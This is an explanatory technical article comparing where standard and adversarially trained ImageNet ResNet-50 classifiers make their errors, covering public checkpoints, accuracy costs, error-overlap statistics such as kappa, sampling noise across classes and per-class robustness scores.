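# Where standard and adversarially robust ImageNet ResNet-50 models make their errors

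## The two models and the question

An image classifier assigns each photograph to one category from a fixed list. Neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs, but someone who knows a network can change its answer by altering a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. In one common demonstration, a network labels a photograph of a pig correctly but labels a near-identical copy "airliner". Researchers call the altered copy an adversarial example. The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images instead of ordinary ones. This gives partial protection, but the defended network makes more mistakes on ordinary photographs.

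It is easy to look up how many more errors the robust model makes than the standard one, but harder to say where those extra errors fall. They may be concentrated in the categories and kinds of image that the standard model already often got wrong, in which case anyone who knows the standard model's weaknesses roughly knows the robust model's. Or they may fall on kinds of image that the standard model rarely got wrong.

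### ImageNet and ResNet-50

Most of the evidence used here comes from one dataset and one network design. The dataset is a version of ImageNet that contains labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Some classes are broad, such as purses, syringes and monasteries, and others are very narrow, such as the Rhodesian ridgeback and other individual dog breeds. Each class has about 1,300 training images for the network to learn from and 50 validation images that researchers set aside for testing.

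With only 50 validation images per class, one extra mistake raises a class's validation error by two percentage points. For this reason, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, ran their failure analysis on the training images. But the network has already learned from those images, so its mistakes on them may not match its mistakes on new ones.

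ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 50 layers and shortcut connections that add the input of each block of layers to its output. It turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 2,048 small maps, each of which marks where in the image some visual pattern appears. The network then averages each map, which leaves 2,048 numbers, called the penultimate layer. The final layer uses these numbers to compute a score for each of the 1,000 classes, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Researchers also use the penultimate layer's numbers as a ready-made description of what an image contains.

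Both models are ResNet-50s, so their architecture cannot explain a difference in their errors. The standard model was trained on ordinary ImageNet images, and the robust model was trained with adversarial training.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to lower its average loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Adversarial training lowers the average of a worst case instead. With *θ* for the weights, *x* for an image, *y* for its label and *ℓ* for the loss, the objective is

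$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le \varepsilon} \ell(h_\theta(x'),y)\right]$$

The inner step of adversarial training takes one training image and searches for the altered version *x′* with the highest loss, among all versions that differ from the original by at most the perturbation budget *ε*. The outer step then changes the weights to lower the loss on that altered version. The two steps alternate many times over the whole training set. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, point out that the many published variants of adversarial training all fit this min-max pattern.

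Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of this size, so the search just takes a few steps that increase the loss. One of the public families of robust models used three steps, each two-thirds of the budget long, so each weight update needed about four gradient computations instead of the one needed in ordinary training. The outer step then treats the altered image as fixed. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, justifies this if the search has found a true maximum and the loss is smooth enough. Neither condition is guaranteed for a neural network, so the theorem is more a motivation than a proof, but the method works in practice.

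The objective has no separate term for ordinary images. The unaltered image is one of the allowed versions, so the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the ordinary loss, and training lowers that bound. But the weights that minimize the worst-case loss generally don't minimize the ordinary loss, so accuracy on ordinary images can be lower.

An attacker's budget limits the size of the change to an image, and a norm is the rule for measuring that size. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single colour value, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 4 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An image of this size has 150,528 colour values, so an ℓ2 budget of 3, spread evenly, allows each of them to change by about 2 steps out of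 255. The two budgets allow different attacks, so "the robust model" can refer to at least two models, trained against different attackers. An attacker could use the whole ℓ2 budget to turn three black pixels white, which would exceed the ℓ∞ budget. An attack that changes every colour value by the full ℓ∞ budget has an ℓ2 size of about 6, twice the ℓ2 budget.

### The public checkpoints and what robustness costs

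Training a robust ImageNet model takes a lot of compute, so most researchers download a set of trained weights, called a checkpoint. Two families of checkpoints are relevant here.

The older family comes with MadryLab's *robustness*, a code library that students in an MIT research group wrote for training and testing such models. It includes the standard ResNet-50 from the PyTorch library and ResNet-50s trained at ℓ2 *ε* = 3 and at ℓ∞ *ε* = 4/255. The newer family comes from a 2020 study of transfer learning, which reuses a network trained on one task as the starting point for another. In that study, robust ImageNet models were often better starting points than standard ones, though they were less accurate on ImageNet. Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023) is a public copy of the study's checkpoints.

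Clean error is the share of unperturbed images that a model misclassifies. Robust error is the share it misclassifies when an attacker may alter each image within the perturbation budget. Accuracy is 100% minus the corresponding error.

| Family | Model | Clean accuracy | Clean error | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *robustness* library | Standard | 76.13% | 23.87% | |
| | ℓ2, *ε* = 3 | 57.90% | 42.10% | 18.23 |
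| | ℓ∞, *ε* = 4/255 | 62.42% | 37.58% | 13.71 |
| Transfer-learning study | Standard | 75.80% | 24.20% | |
| | ℓ2, *ε* = 3 | 62.83% | 37.17% | 12.97 |
| | ℓ∞, *ε* = 4/255 | 63.86% | 36.14% | 11.94 |

The robust models have 12 to 18 points lower clean accuracy than the standard ones, depending on the checkpoint. The two ℓ2 rows both describe a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet at ℓ2 *ε* = 3, but their accuracies differ by almost five points. MadryLab reused the settings of standard training without tuning them, which may account for part of the difference. A study that reports results for "the ℓ2 *ε* = 3 ResNet-50" without naming the release therefore omits an important detail, because the less accurate release has more errors to distribute. The transfer-learning family gives the cleaner comparison, because its standard and robust models were trained on the same 90-pass schedule. Benz and colleagues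 used that family to compare robust ImageNet models.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy but makes the model much more resistant to attack. In MadryLab's tests, the standard model classified 0.04% of images correctly under an ℓ∞ attack of size 4/255, while the model trained against attacks of that size classified 33.58% correctly. Under an ℓ2 attack of size 3, the figures were 0.13% and 35.16%. Even at a sixth of that ℓ2 size, the standard model's accuracy was only 3.35%.

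Robust error depends on the attack used to measure it. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the same ℓ∞ checkpoint with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, and found a robust accuracy of 29.22%, compared with MadryLab's 33.58%. A published robust error is best read as a lower bound, since a better attack can only raise it. Clean error does not depend on an attack, though small differences between software versions move it by a few tenths of a point. The ranking gives this checkpoint a clean accuracy of 62.56%, compared with MadryLab's 62.42%.

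Robustness also does not always come with a loss of 12 to 18 points. The top entry in the same ranking, a Swin-L network, reaches 78.62% clean accuracy, which is higher than the standard ResNet-50's, and 59.68% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 4/255. It is a much larger network of a different design, so the fair comparison would be with a standard Swin-L. The two ResNet-50 models are now far from the best available, but researchers have examined their errors more closely than those of any other pair.

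### Error rate, base error rate and error coverage

Overall accuracy cannot show where a model's errors occur, so Singla and colleagues define three quantities for a set of images *S* and a subgroup *C* within it.

- The **error rate** of *C* is the number of misclassified images in *C* divided by the number of images in *C*.
- The **base error rate** is the error rate of the whole set *S*.
- The **error coverage** of *C* is the number of misclassified images in *C* divided by the number of misclassified images in *S*.

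A subgroup's error rate is the fraction of its images that the model misclassifies, and its error coverage is the fraction of all the model's errors that fall in the subgroup. A very small subgroup can have a high error rate and still account for few of the errors, while a large one can account for most of them merely because it contains most of the images. Error coverage equals the subgroup's share of the images multiplied by the ratio of its error rate to the base error rate.

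To see how errors can change when one model replaces another, suppose a class has 50 photographs of one dog breed, 20 taken indoors and 30 outdoors.

| | Images | Standard model's errors | Robust model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Outdoors | 30 | 2 | 8 |
| Whole class | 50 | 10 | 20 |

The base error rate doubles, from 20% to 40%. The indoor error rate rises from 40% to 60%, but indoor error coverage, the share of all errors that come from indoor photographs, falls from 80% to 60%. The outdoor error rate rises from about 7% to 27%, so both subgroups get worse by the same 20 points, and by that measure the errors have not moved. Whether errors "moved" depends on the measure, so we have to choose one before comparing results.

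The set *S* can be all of ImageNet, with each class as a subgroup, or a single class with subgroups inside it. Singla and colleagues group a class's images in two ways, by true label and by predicted label. For "goldfish", errors in the label group are goldfish images that the model classified as something else, and errors in the prediction group are images of other things that it classified as goldfish. A model can improve on one group and get worse on the other. Unless stated otherwise, a class's error rate means the rate for images with that true label.

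### Four questions in one

The question of whether adversarial training changes where a model makes errors has four parts. Does error rise in every class? Does the gap between the best and worst classes widen? Does the order of the classes from easiest to hardest change? Within a class, do the standard and robust models misclassify different images?

Average accuracy is not enough to answer any of these questions. The three robust models below are invented, for a problem with three classes of equal size. Each has an average error 13 points higher than the standard model's, which is about the real difference in the transfer-learning family.

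| Error rate | Class A | Class B | Class C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Robust, even rise | 23% | 33% | 43% | 33% |
| Robust, wider gap | 13% | 33% | 53% | 33% |
| Robust, reversed order | 43% | 33% | 23% | 33% |

In the even rise, error increases by the same amount in every class, so the order of the classes and the gap between them stay the same. In the wider gap, the order also stays the same, but error rises by 23 points in class C and only 3 in class A. In the reversed order, the gap is as wide as before, but class C has improved and the class that had the lowest error now has the highest.

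The answer matters to an engineer who wants to replace a standard model with a robust one, because few products need all 1,000 classes. If error rises in only some classes, a product that handles a few dozen may lose much less or much more accuracy than the 13-point average, so the engineer has to check the classes the product uses.

The gap matters wherever a model must be judged by its worst class. Benz and colleagues give the example of a driving system that has acceptable average accuracy but performs poorly on the class "human". They add that an attacker can choose to target the weakest class. Replacing a model can keep average accuracy tolerable and still push one class below a safe level.

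A team that has run a standard model for a year has probably sent its worst classes to human review or collected more training images for them. If the team switches to a robust model and the order of classes by error rate stays the same, these safeguards still cover the right classes, though they may not be enough. If the order changes, the safeguards no longer cover the classes that need them most.

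Two models can have the same error rate on a class and still fail on completely different images. In the transfer-learning family, the standard model misclassifies 24.20% of images and the ℓ2 robust model 37.17%. From these rates alone, the robust model could fail on every image the standard model fails on, plus 6,485 more of the 50,000 validation images, or the two models could have no failures in common. If they had none in common, replacing the standard model with the robust one would correct about 12,100 errors and introduce about 18,600, so a user whose pictures had always been classified correctly could start seeing errors. With no overlap, but not with full overlap, an engineer could also catch every error by running both models and sending each disagreement to a person, because whenever one model was wrong, the other would be right.

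## How to tell a shift in errors from a general rise

Suppose a test set has two classes of equal size. The standard model misclassifies 10% of the images in the easy class and 40% in the hard one, and the robust model misclassifies 30% and 60%. Error has risen by 20 points in each class. Here are five ways to compare the two classes:

| Measure | Standard model | Robust model | Inequality between classes |
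|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the classes | Easy, hard | Easy, hard | Unchanged |
| Gap in error | 30 points | 30 points | Unchanged |
| Hard class's error divided by easy class's error | 4 | 2 | Smaller |
| Hard class's share of all errors | 80% | 67% | Smaller |
| Easy class's accuracy divided by hard class's accuracy | 1.5 | 1.75 | Larger |

A researcher could truthfully report from these four error rates that adversarial training left the classes as unequal as before, made them more equal, or made them less equal.

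Error ratios need the most care. An error ratio is the error rate on one kind of image divided by the model's overall error rate, and adding the same amount to two unequal rates brings their ratio closer to 1. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares a standard model with adversarially trained ones on ImageNet-X, a set of labels that record how each ImageNet photograph differs from the typical image of its class. The standard model has the lower overall error, but the adversarially trained models have better error ratios on images with unusual style or texture. A general rise in error could produce this improvement by itself. In the two-class example, the hard class's error ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.33 even though its error rises by 20 points.

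Ratios of accuracy have the opposite bias, because subtracting the same amount from two unequal accuracies moves their ratio further from 1. This bias also affects comparisons between datasets, such as the ratio of a model's accuracy on ObjectNet (a test set of objects photographed in unusual settings) to its accuracy on ImageNet.

The right measure depends on what a general rise would look like. If it adds the same number of points to every class's error, the gap between classes stays constant, and any change in the gap is a shift. If it multiplies every class's error by the same factor, each class's share of the errors stays constant. In the example, multiplying would have given errors of 18% and 72%, keeping the hard class's share at 80% but widening the gap from 30 points to 54.

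Neither rule can hold for every ImageNet class. Between the standard and ℓ2 robust models of the transfer-learning family, overall error rises by 13 points, or by a factor of 1.54. A class that starts at 95% error cannot get 13 points worse, and multiplying by 1.54 would push the error of any class that starts above 65% past 100%.

Standard networks of different sizes follow neither rule. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) trained large groups of standard ResNets and recorded how often each group classified each image correctly. Larger networks gained most on images that smaller networks got right often but not always. If this also holds in reverse, a network that gets weaker for any reason will lose most on images of middling difficulty. Classes with many such images would then lose more accuracy than very easy or very hard classes, even if adversarial training had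 no special effect on them. No formula predicts the size of this effect, so researchers have to measure it with a weaker standard model.

### Comparing a thousand classes

With 1,000 classes, researchers need measures that summarise the whole list. A common starting point is the class-wise deviation from mean accuracy,

$$d_c = a_c - \bar{a}$$

where *a_c* is the model's accuracy on class *c* and *ā* is its mean accuracy over all classes. In the two-class example the deviations are +15 and −15 points for both models. Subtracting the mean removes any drop that is the same in every class, and the standard deviation of what remains measures how unequal the classes are.

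A rank correlation compares only the order of the classes. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the two models' lists of ranks. Kendall's version is the share of class pairs that the two models put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Both run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one.

The cosine similarity of the deviations also takes their relative sizes into account:

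$$\cos(d,d')=\frac{\sum_c d_c\,d'_c}{\sqrt{\sum_c d_c^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c d_c'^2}}$$

Because the deviations average to zero, the cosine equals the ordinary correlation between the two models' class accuracies. It does not change if every deviation doubles. Two of the three invented robust models in the previous section, the one with the even rise and the one with the wider gap, have a cosine and a rank correlation of 1 with the standard model. Anyone who reports either measure should therefore also report the spread of the deviations.

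Subtracting each model's mean accuracy before computing the cosine makes a large difference. If a standard model has a mean accuracy of 76% with a spread of 15 points between classes, and a robust model has a mean of 58% with a spread of 20, the cosine without subtraction would be about 0.93 even if their class accuracies were unrelated. Benz and colleagues use cosine similarity for their main comparisons and describe it as the similarity of "the class-wise accuracies", which leaves it unclear whether they subtracted the mean. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that networks classify almost perfectly, they report a cosine of 0.64 between two networks. Without subtraction, two lists of accuracies that all lie above 90% cannot have a cosine below 0.99, so they must have subtracted the mean there, and presumably did so on ImageNet too.

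### Overlap on single images

The measures above compare whole classes, so they cannot show whether two models fail on the same photographs. For that purpose, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters, and called it error consistency. Both models classify the same images, and the researcher records only whether each answer is right or wrong. The observed agreement, *c_obs*, is the share of images that both models get right or both get wrong. Two models with accuracies *p₁* and *p₂* that made their errors independently would agree by chance on a share

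$$c_{exp}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

and kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most there could be:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

A kappa of 0 means no more overlap than expected by chance, and a kappa of 1 means the models fail on exactly the same images. If both models mislabel an image, that counts as agreement even when their labels differ, for example when one labels a terrier "sofa" and the other labels it "bucket".

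Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that kappa can never be high between two models with very different accuracies. It is therefore only partly disentangled from accuracy, although Geirhos and colleagues presented it as fully so. Suppose a standard model has 76% accuracy, a robust model has 58%, and the robust model repeats all of the standard model's errors and adds its own. The models then disagree only on the 18% of images that the robust model alone gets wrong, so they agree on 82%. Chance agreement is 0.76 × 0.58 + 0.24 × 0.42, or about 54%. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.61, and no pair with these accuracies can score higher. A reader who assumes the maximum is 1 would conclude from 0.61 that the models fail on rather different images, even though the robust model has not corrected any of the standard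 model's errors.

The ceiling also depends on the checkpoint. For the ℓ2 *ε* = 3 models and their standard counterparts, it is 0.60 in the *robustness* library and 0.70 in the transfer-learning family, so kappas from the two families are not directly comparable.

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) uses a quantity that is easier to interpret, the dominance probability. This is the share of images that the less accurate model gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. Observed agreement equals 1, minus the difference in accuracy, minus twice the dominance probability. Among the paper's 66 ImageNet models, the dominance probability was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs, and it was smaller for pairs further apart in accuracy.

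This lets us estimate what kappa an ordinary weaker model would have. At accuracies of 76% and 58%, a dominance probability of zero gives the maximum kappa of 0.61, 5% gives 0.39 and 9% gives 0.21. If the errors were independent, the dominance probability would be about 14%. A kappa of 0.4 or 0.5 between a standard and a robust model would therefore be unremarkable. The dominance probability is also worth reporting because it is the share of images that switching to the robust model would correct.

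Very easy and very hard images also raise kappa. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) ran eleven very different models on the ImageNet validation set, including a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at the small budget of ℓ2 *ε* = 1. At least ten of the models were right on 46.0% of the images, and at least ten were wrong on another 11.5%. Only the remaining 42.5% could reveal much difference between two models. Removing the very easy and very hard images lowered kappa sharply, in many cases to near zero.

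Meding and colleagues argue that the fall in agreement is not merely a by-product of removing images, since any two models could still have agreed on the rest. That is true of a single pair, but removing the images on which nearly all models agree must lower the average agreement somewhat, so the size of the fall is hard to interpret. Even so, the fall implies that a high kappa on all of ImageNet may reflect its photographs more than the two models.

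### Noise from fifty images per class

A class's measured accuracy depends on which 50 photographs happen to be in the validation set. If the model's true accuracy on the class is *p*, the standard error of the measured accuracy over *n* images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 images per class, the standard error of a class's measured accuracy is about 6 points at an accuracy of 76% and 7 points at 58%. A class on which the robust model's true accuracy is 58% could plausibly score 44% or 72%.

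This sampling noise affects lists of "worst classes" most. If the robust model had a true accuracy of 58% on every one of the 1,000 classes, its ten lowest scores would still average about 40%. Real classes do differ in difficulty, but some make the list partly because their 50 photographs happened to be hard. Two lists can therefore differ even when the true order of the classes is the same. For the same reason, the standard model's worst classes would tend to score closer to the rest on a new set of photographs, even though the model had not improved on them.

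Klein and colleagues found the same problem in rankings of models. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares networks with brains and human behaviour, one model clearly had the highest error consistency with humans, but any of the other nine in the top ten could have been second. Their remedy, which also works for rankings of classes, is to draw a random sample of images from the test set, with replacement and of the same size as the set, recompute the ranking, and repeat this many times. A class that moves in and out of the bottom twenty between samples should not be described as one of the worst.

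Noise also lowers the correlation between the two models' class accuracies. If the true accuracies had a spread of 15 points in both models and a true correlation of 1, testing each model on its own 50 images per class would give an observed correlation of about 0.85. Testing both on the same images would raise it to roughly 0.9, because a photograph that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so the models share some of the noise. An observed correlation of 0.9 between a standard and a robust model could therefore occur even if the order of the classes had not changed.

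Testing both models on the same images also gives a more precise estimate of how much one class changed. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a standard error of about 9 points for their difference. Comparing the models image by image reduces this to about 7, if the robust model corrects the standard model's errors on 5% of the images. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same point about language model tests, where unpaired intervals are much wider than paired ones. Even with a standard error of 7 points, a class stands out only if its change differs from the average change by about 14 points, and about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass the usual 5% test by chance.

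Kappa is even less usable within a class. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, its 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, and they recommend at least 1,000. Since the width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, it would be nearly 0.6 for one ImageNet class and about 0.02 for the whole validation set. Kappa is therefore best used on the full set or on large groups of classes.

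### A second standard model

A number called the seed fixes the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images, so retraining the standard model with a different seed produces a slightly different model. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) tested 50 seeds on a network with pretrained weights and found that the seed alone could change ImageNet accuracy by about half a percentage point.

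The effect on single images is much larger. Meding and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changing one thing at a time. Changing the starting weights gave a kappa of about 0.7 with the original network, and changing the architecture or optimiser gave about the same. At their average accuracy of 69%, a kappa of 0.7 means that two networks disagree on about 13% of images. Each network is right on about half of these, so retraining alone "corrects" roughly 6% of images, or about 3,200 in the validation set, and introduces about as many new errors.

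Comparing two standard models therefore shows how much of an apparent shift could come from the randomness of training. If the robust model changes the order of the classes, or corrects the first standard model's errors, no more than the second standard model does, then that randomness is enough to explain the difference. But the two standard models are about equally accurate, so comparing them cannot show what effect a general rise in error would have.

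### A weaker standard model

To tell a shift in errors from a general rise, researchers need a standard model that is about as inaccurate as the robust one. If both models have the same pattern of errors across classes and subgroups, lower accuracy is enough to explain the robust model's pattern. If their patterns differ more than those of two training runs that differ only in random seed, adversarial training has shifted the errors in a way that lower accuracy alone does not. Matching accuracy also removes the ceiling on kappa, allowing it to reach 1. Klein and colleagues show that if one of two equally accurate models copies the other's answers some of the time and otherwise answers independently, kappa is the share of answers it copies.

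There are many ways to make a model weaker, including shorter training, fewer training images and a smaller network, and they may not spread the extra errors in the same way. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* shows that architecture alone can move errors between classes. It compared 50 standard ResNets with extra layers and 50 with wider layers, which had almost identical average accuracies of 78.00% and 77.97%. The two designs still differed significantly on 419 of the 1,000 classes, compared with about 50 expected by chance. It is therefore safer to weaken a ResNet-50 itself, and to try both shorter training and fewer training images.

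Most of these differences were tiny. On 68 classes of buildings, other structures and geological formations, the wider networks scored 74.9% and the deeper ones 74.6%. Differences between classes accounted for only 11% of the variance in how the two designs differed on single images. With 50 networks of each design, a test can detect differences that no user would notice, so the size of a shift matters more than the number of classes with a significant difference. Since all 100 networks were tested on the same 50 photographs of each class, testing more networks cannot show that a difference would hold for new photographs.

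Such a study could also follow research on pruning, which removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) compares populations of pruned and unpruned ImageNet networks. Accuracy differed significantly on 170 classes with half the weights removed, and on 372 with 70% removed.

No published study seems to have applied the accuracy-matched control to the class or subgroup errors of an adversarially trained model. Benz and colleagues compared the standard and robust ResNet-50s directly, so their results cannot separate the effect of adversarial training from the effect of a 13-point drop in accuracy. Compute is not much of an obstacle, because ordinary training needs far less of it than adversarial training, and a deliberately weak model can stop training early.

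### Separate images for discovery and testing

Even with both extra models, a researcher who picks the worst classes and measures their error on the same images will overstate how bad they are. Choosing the classes or subgroups on one half of the images and measuring them on the other keeps the luck of particular photographs from inflating the result. This is especially important for subgroups found by automated search, because the search tries many candidate groups and keeps those with the highest error rates, which are also the most likely to be flukes.

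Splitting the validation set in half leaves 25 images per class, which raises the per-class standard errors to about 9 points for the standard model and 10 for the robust one. Single classes are then nearly useless as evidence, but error on groups of classes can still be measured well. If a researcher picks the standard model's 100 worst classes on one half, the other half contains 2,500 images of them, enough to measure either model's error on the group to within about one point.

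## Comparing the models class by class

### Clean accuracy in each class

Benz and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two models. They measured how far the accuracy on each class deviated from the mean for a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. The two sets of deviations looked alike, so classes that were hard for the standard model tended to be hard for the robust one too, but the robust model's deviations were generally larger. Of the three invented robust models in the first section, the one with the wider gap is closest to this result. Benz and colleagues' robust model was probably trained at ℓ2 *ε* = 3, the budget they give for their other robust ImageNet networks.

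*Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers*, a follow-up by the same group (Benz, Zhang and colleagues), repeats both observations for several architectures. It adds that the increase in deviations is easier to see on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Neither paper's discussion quantifies the increase for ImageNet.

Benz and colleagues plot the cosine similarity between the standard and robust ResNet-50s but don't discuss its size. Their other results give some idea of what counts as high. Among standard ImageNet networks of different architectures, every pair had a cosine similarity above 0.88, and the most similar pair, a Wide ResNet and a ResNeXt, reached 0.95. Among five robust architectures trained at ℓ2 *ε* = 3, every pair was above 0.92.

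The ImageNet cosines, like those for MNIST, must have been computed from deviations from the mean accuracy, not from raw accuracies, so 0.88 is a high correlation. Two unrelated lists of class accuracies with a mean of 76% and a spread of 15 points would have a raw cosine of 76² / (76² + 15²), or about 0.96. A raw cosine near 0.88 would therefore mean that one network tended to do well on the classes where the other did badly, but the plots show the opposite.

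Benz and colleagues interpret the higher correlation between robust networks as a sign that they learn similar features. Sampling noise may contribute to the difference, because it lowers a correlation less when accuracy varies more between classes. If the true spread in class accuracy were 15 points for standard networks and 20 for robust ones, noise alone would reduce a perfect correlation to about 0.86 between two standard networks and 0.90 between two robust ones. The real effect is smaller because all the networks share the same test images, so noise probably explains only part of the difference.

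The larger deviations are also hard to credit to adversarial training itself. Noise cannot explain them, since the standard error of a class's accuracy rises only from about 6 points to 7. But a general loss of accuracy could. Suppose something weakens a standard model and cuts the odds of a correct answer (correct answers divided by wrong ones) by 46% in every class:

| | Standard model | Weakened model | Change |
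|---|---|---|---|
| Easy class | 95% | 91% | −4 points |
| Average class | 76% | 63% | −13 points |
| Hard class | 40% | 26% | −14 points |

The weakening is the same for every class and lowers average accuracy by 13 points, as much as the real ℓ2 robust model loses. The gap between the easy and hard classes still grows from 55 points to 65, because the weakening lowers accuracy less for classes near 100%. Comparing the robust model with a standard model of equal accuracy would show how much of the real increase in the gap comes from lower overall accuracy.

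The similarity between the two profiles is easier to explain. Large differences in accuracy between classes are common, even though ImageNet has about the same number of training images in each. In *Classes Are Not Equal*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found such differences across datasets, architectures and model sizes. They attribute them to how the network represents images rather than to a bias in the final layer towards certain classes. Benz and colleagues hold the compatible view that which classes are hard depends mostly on the data, because some classes look very much like others.

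### Errors on single images

No study seems to report how much the errors of the standard ResNet-50 and a robust one overlap on ordinary ImageNet images, either as a kappa or as a dominance probability. The overlap can only be estimated roughly from the available evidence.

Meding and colleagues compared eleven networks and found that 11.5% of the validation images, or about 5,750, were each misclassified by at least ten of them. If the standard ResNet-50 and the robust ℓ2 *ε* = 3 model from the transfer-learning family also misclassify all of these images, the images account for nearly half of the standard model's errors and just under a third of the robust model's.

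The true overlap is probably larger. In every pair of models in Mania and Sra's comparison, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on at most 9% of images. If the same holds here, the robust model repeats at least 63% of the standard model's errors, corrects at most about 4,500, and introduces up to 11,000 new ones. This is an extrapolation from other pairs of networks, and anyone with the two checkpoints could measure the overlap in an afternoon.

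Many of the shared errors come from photographs that also look difficult to people. Meding and colleagues showed people pairs of images, one that the networks always classified correctly and one that they always got wrong, and asked which was easier for a network. People chose correctly 81% of the time, and the least accurate person scored 72%. Adversarial training is unlikely to make such images easy, which limits how much it can change which images a model gets wrong.

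In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested whether robust networks all converge on the same solution. They used the transfer-learning family's ImageNet checkpoints at ℓ2 budgets of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3, and compared different architectures trained at the same budget. For each pair, they measured the share of images that both networks labeled the same way. Average agreement fell as the budget rose.

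Class accuracies do not show which images a network gets right, so this may be compatible with the high cosines that Benz and colleagues found among robust networks. Agreement on labels is also stricter than kappa, because two networks that both misclassify an image must give the same wrong answer to count as agreeing. Less accurate networks misclassify more images, and each image has 999 possible wrong labels, so these networks have more opportunities to disagree.

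But lower accuracy does not seem to be the whole reason. Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layer of the *ε* = 3 networks, training the new one on top of the same penultimate layer for 30 passes through the training set. The rebuilt networks were less accurate than the originals but agreed with each other more than either the original robust networks or standard networks did. The exceptions were pairs that included a rebuilt ResNet-18, which performed poorly.

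On the full ImageNet, the penultimate layers became more similar as the budget rose, but on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, most of the measures showed no such trend for ordinary images. So on the full ImageNet, the disagreement between robust networks appears to arise largely in the final layer. Together with the finding of Cui and colleagues, this suggests that the internal description of the images may determine which classes are hard, while the final layer may help determine which images in those classes are misclassified. Nobody has tested this on a standard and a robust model together, and Klabunde and colleagues did not compare networks across budgets.

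An engineer can probably reuse a list of hard classes from one robust network for another, but may need a new list of the individual photographs that require human review.

### Class differences under attack

Robust error needs a separate analysis because the standard model misclassifies almost every attacked image. Its accuracy of 0.04% under MadryLab's ℓ∞ attack of size 4/255 amounts to 20 of the 50,000 validation images, so at least 980 of the 1,000 classes had a robust error of exactly 100%. Under the ℓ2 attack of size 3, it classified about 65 images correctly. Ranking classes by the standard model's error is therefore not useful at these attack sizes. Any robust model will look more unequal across classes than a model that fails on everything, but this inequality isn't evidence that robust training harmed any class, since hardly any class could have got worse.

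Even under a smaller attack, with an ℓ2 size of 0.5, the standard model's accuracy is only 3.35%, or fewer than two correct images per class on average. Comparing the models class by class would require a much weaker attack, under which the robust model would perform almost as it does on ordinary images.

The robust model's error rate under attack varies by class, and its clean errors account for much of that variation. An image that the model misclassifies without an attack also counts as a robust error. For MadryLab's ℓ∞ checkpoint, the public ranking lists a clean error of 37.44% and a robust error of 70.78%, so more than half of the robust errors were already errors before the attack. A class with 30% clean accuracy cannot have more than 30% robust accuracy, so classes that are hard on ordinary images will tend to be hard under attack as well.

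Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, compare the classes of five ImageNet models, all adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks. They do not run attacks themselves. Instead, they compute a score for each image from the probabilities the network assigns to the classes:

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{p_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}p_j(x),\ 0\Big\}$$

Here *p_y* is the probability of the correct class and *p_j* is the probability of another class *j*. A misclassified image scores 0, and an image that the network classifies correctly with complete certainty scores about 1.253. The class score is the average over the class's images. Shah and colleagues present it as a guarantee that, on average, an attacker would need an ℓ2 change of at least that size to alter the prediction.

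They then measure inequality between the class scores in several ways. The simplest is the range, the best class's score minus the worst's. Another is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It takes the average difference between two classes and divides it by twice the mean score, so it measures inequality relative to the model's overall level. Reversing that division recovers the average difference itself, which is the last column here:

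| Model | Robust accuracy | Mean score | Range | Gini coefficient | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50-2, transfer-learning family | 38.14% | 0.545 | 1.231 | 0.299 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, transfer-learning family | 34.96% | 0.444 | 1.198 | 0.350 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, *robustness* library | 29.22% | 0.446 | 1.196 | 0.361 | 0.32 |
| Network from a faster form of adversarial training | 26.24% | 0.360 | 1.148 | 0.388 | 0.28 |
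| ResNet-18, transfer-learning family | 25.32% | 0.280 | 1.126 | 0.454 | 0.25 |

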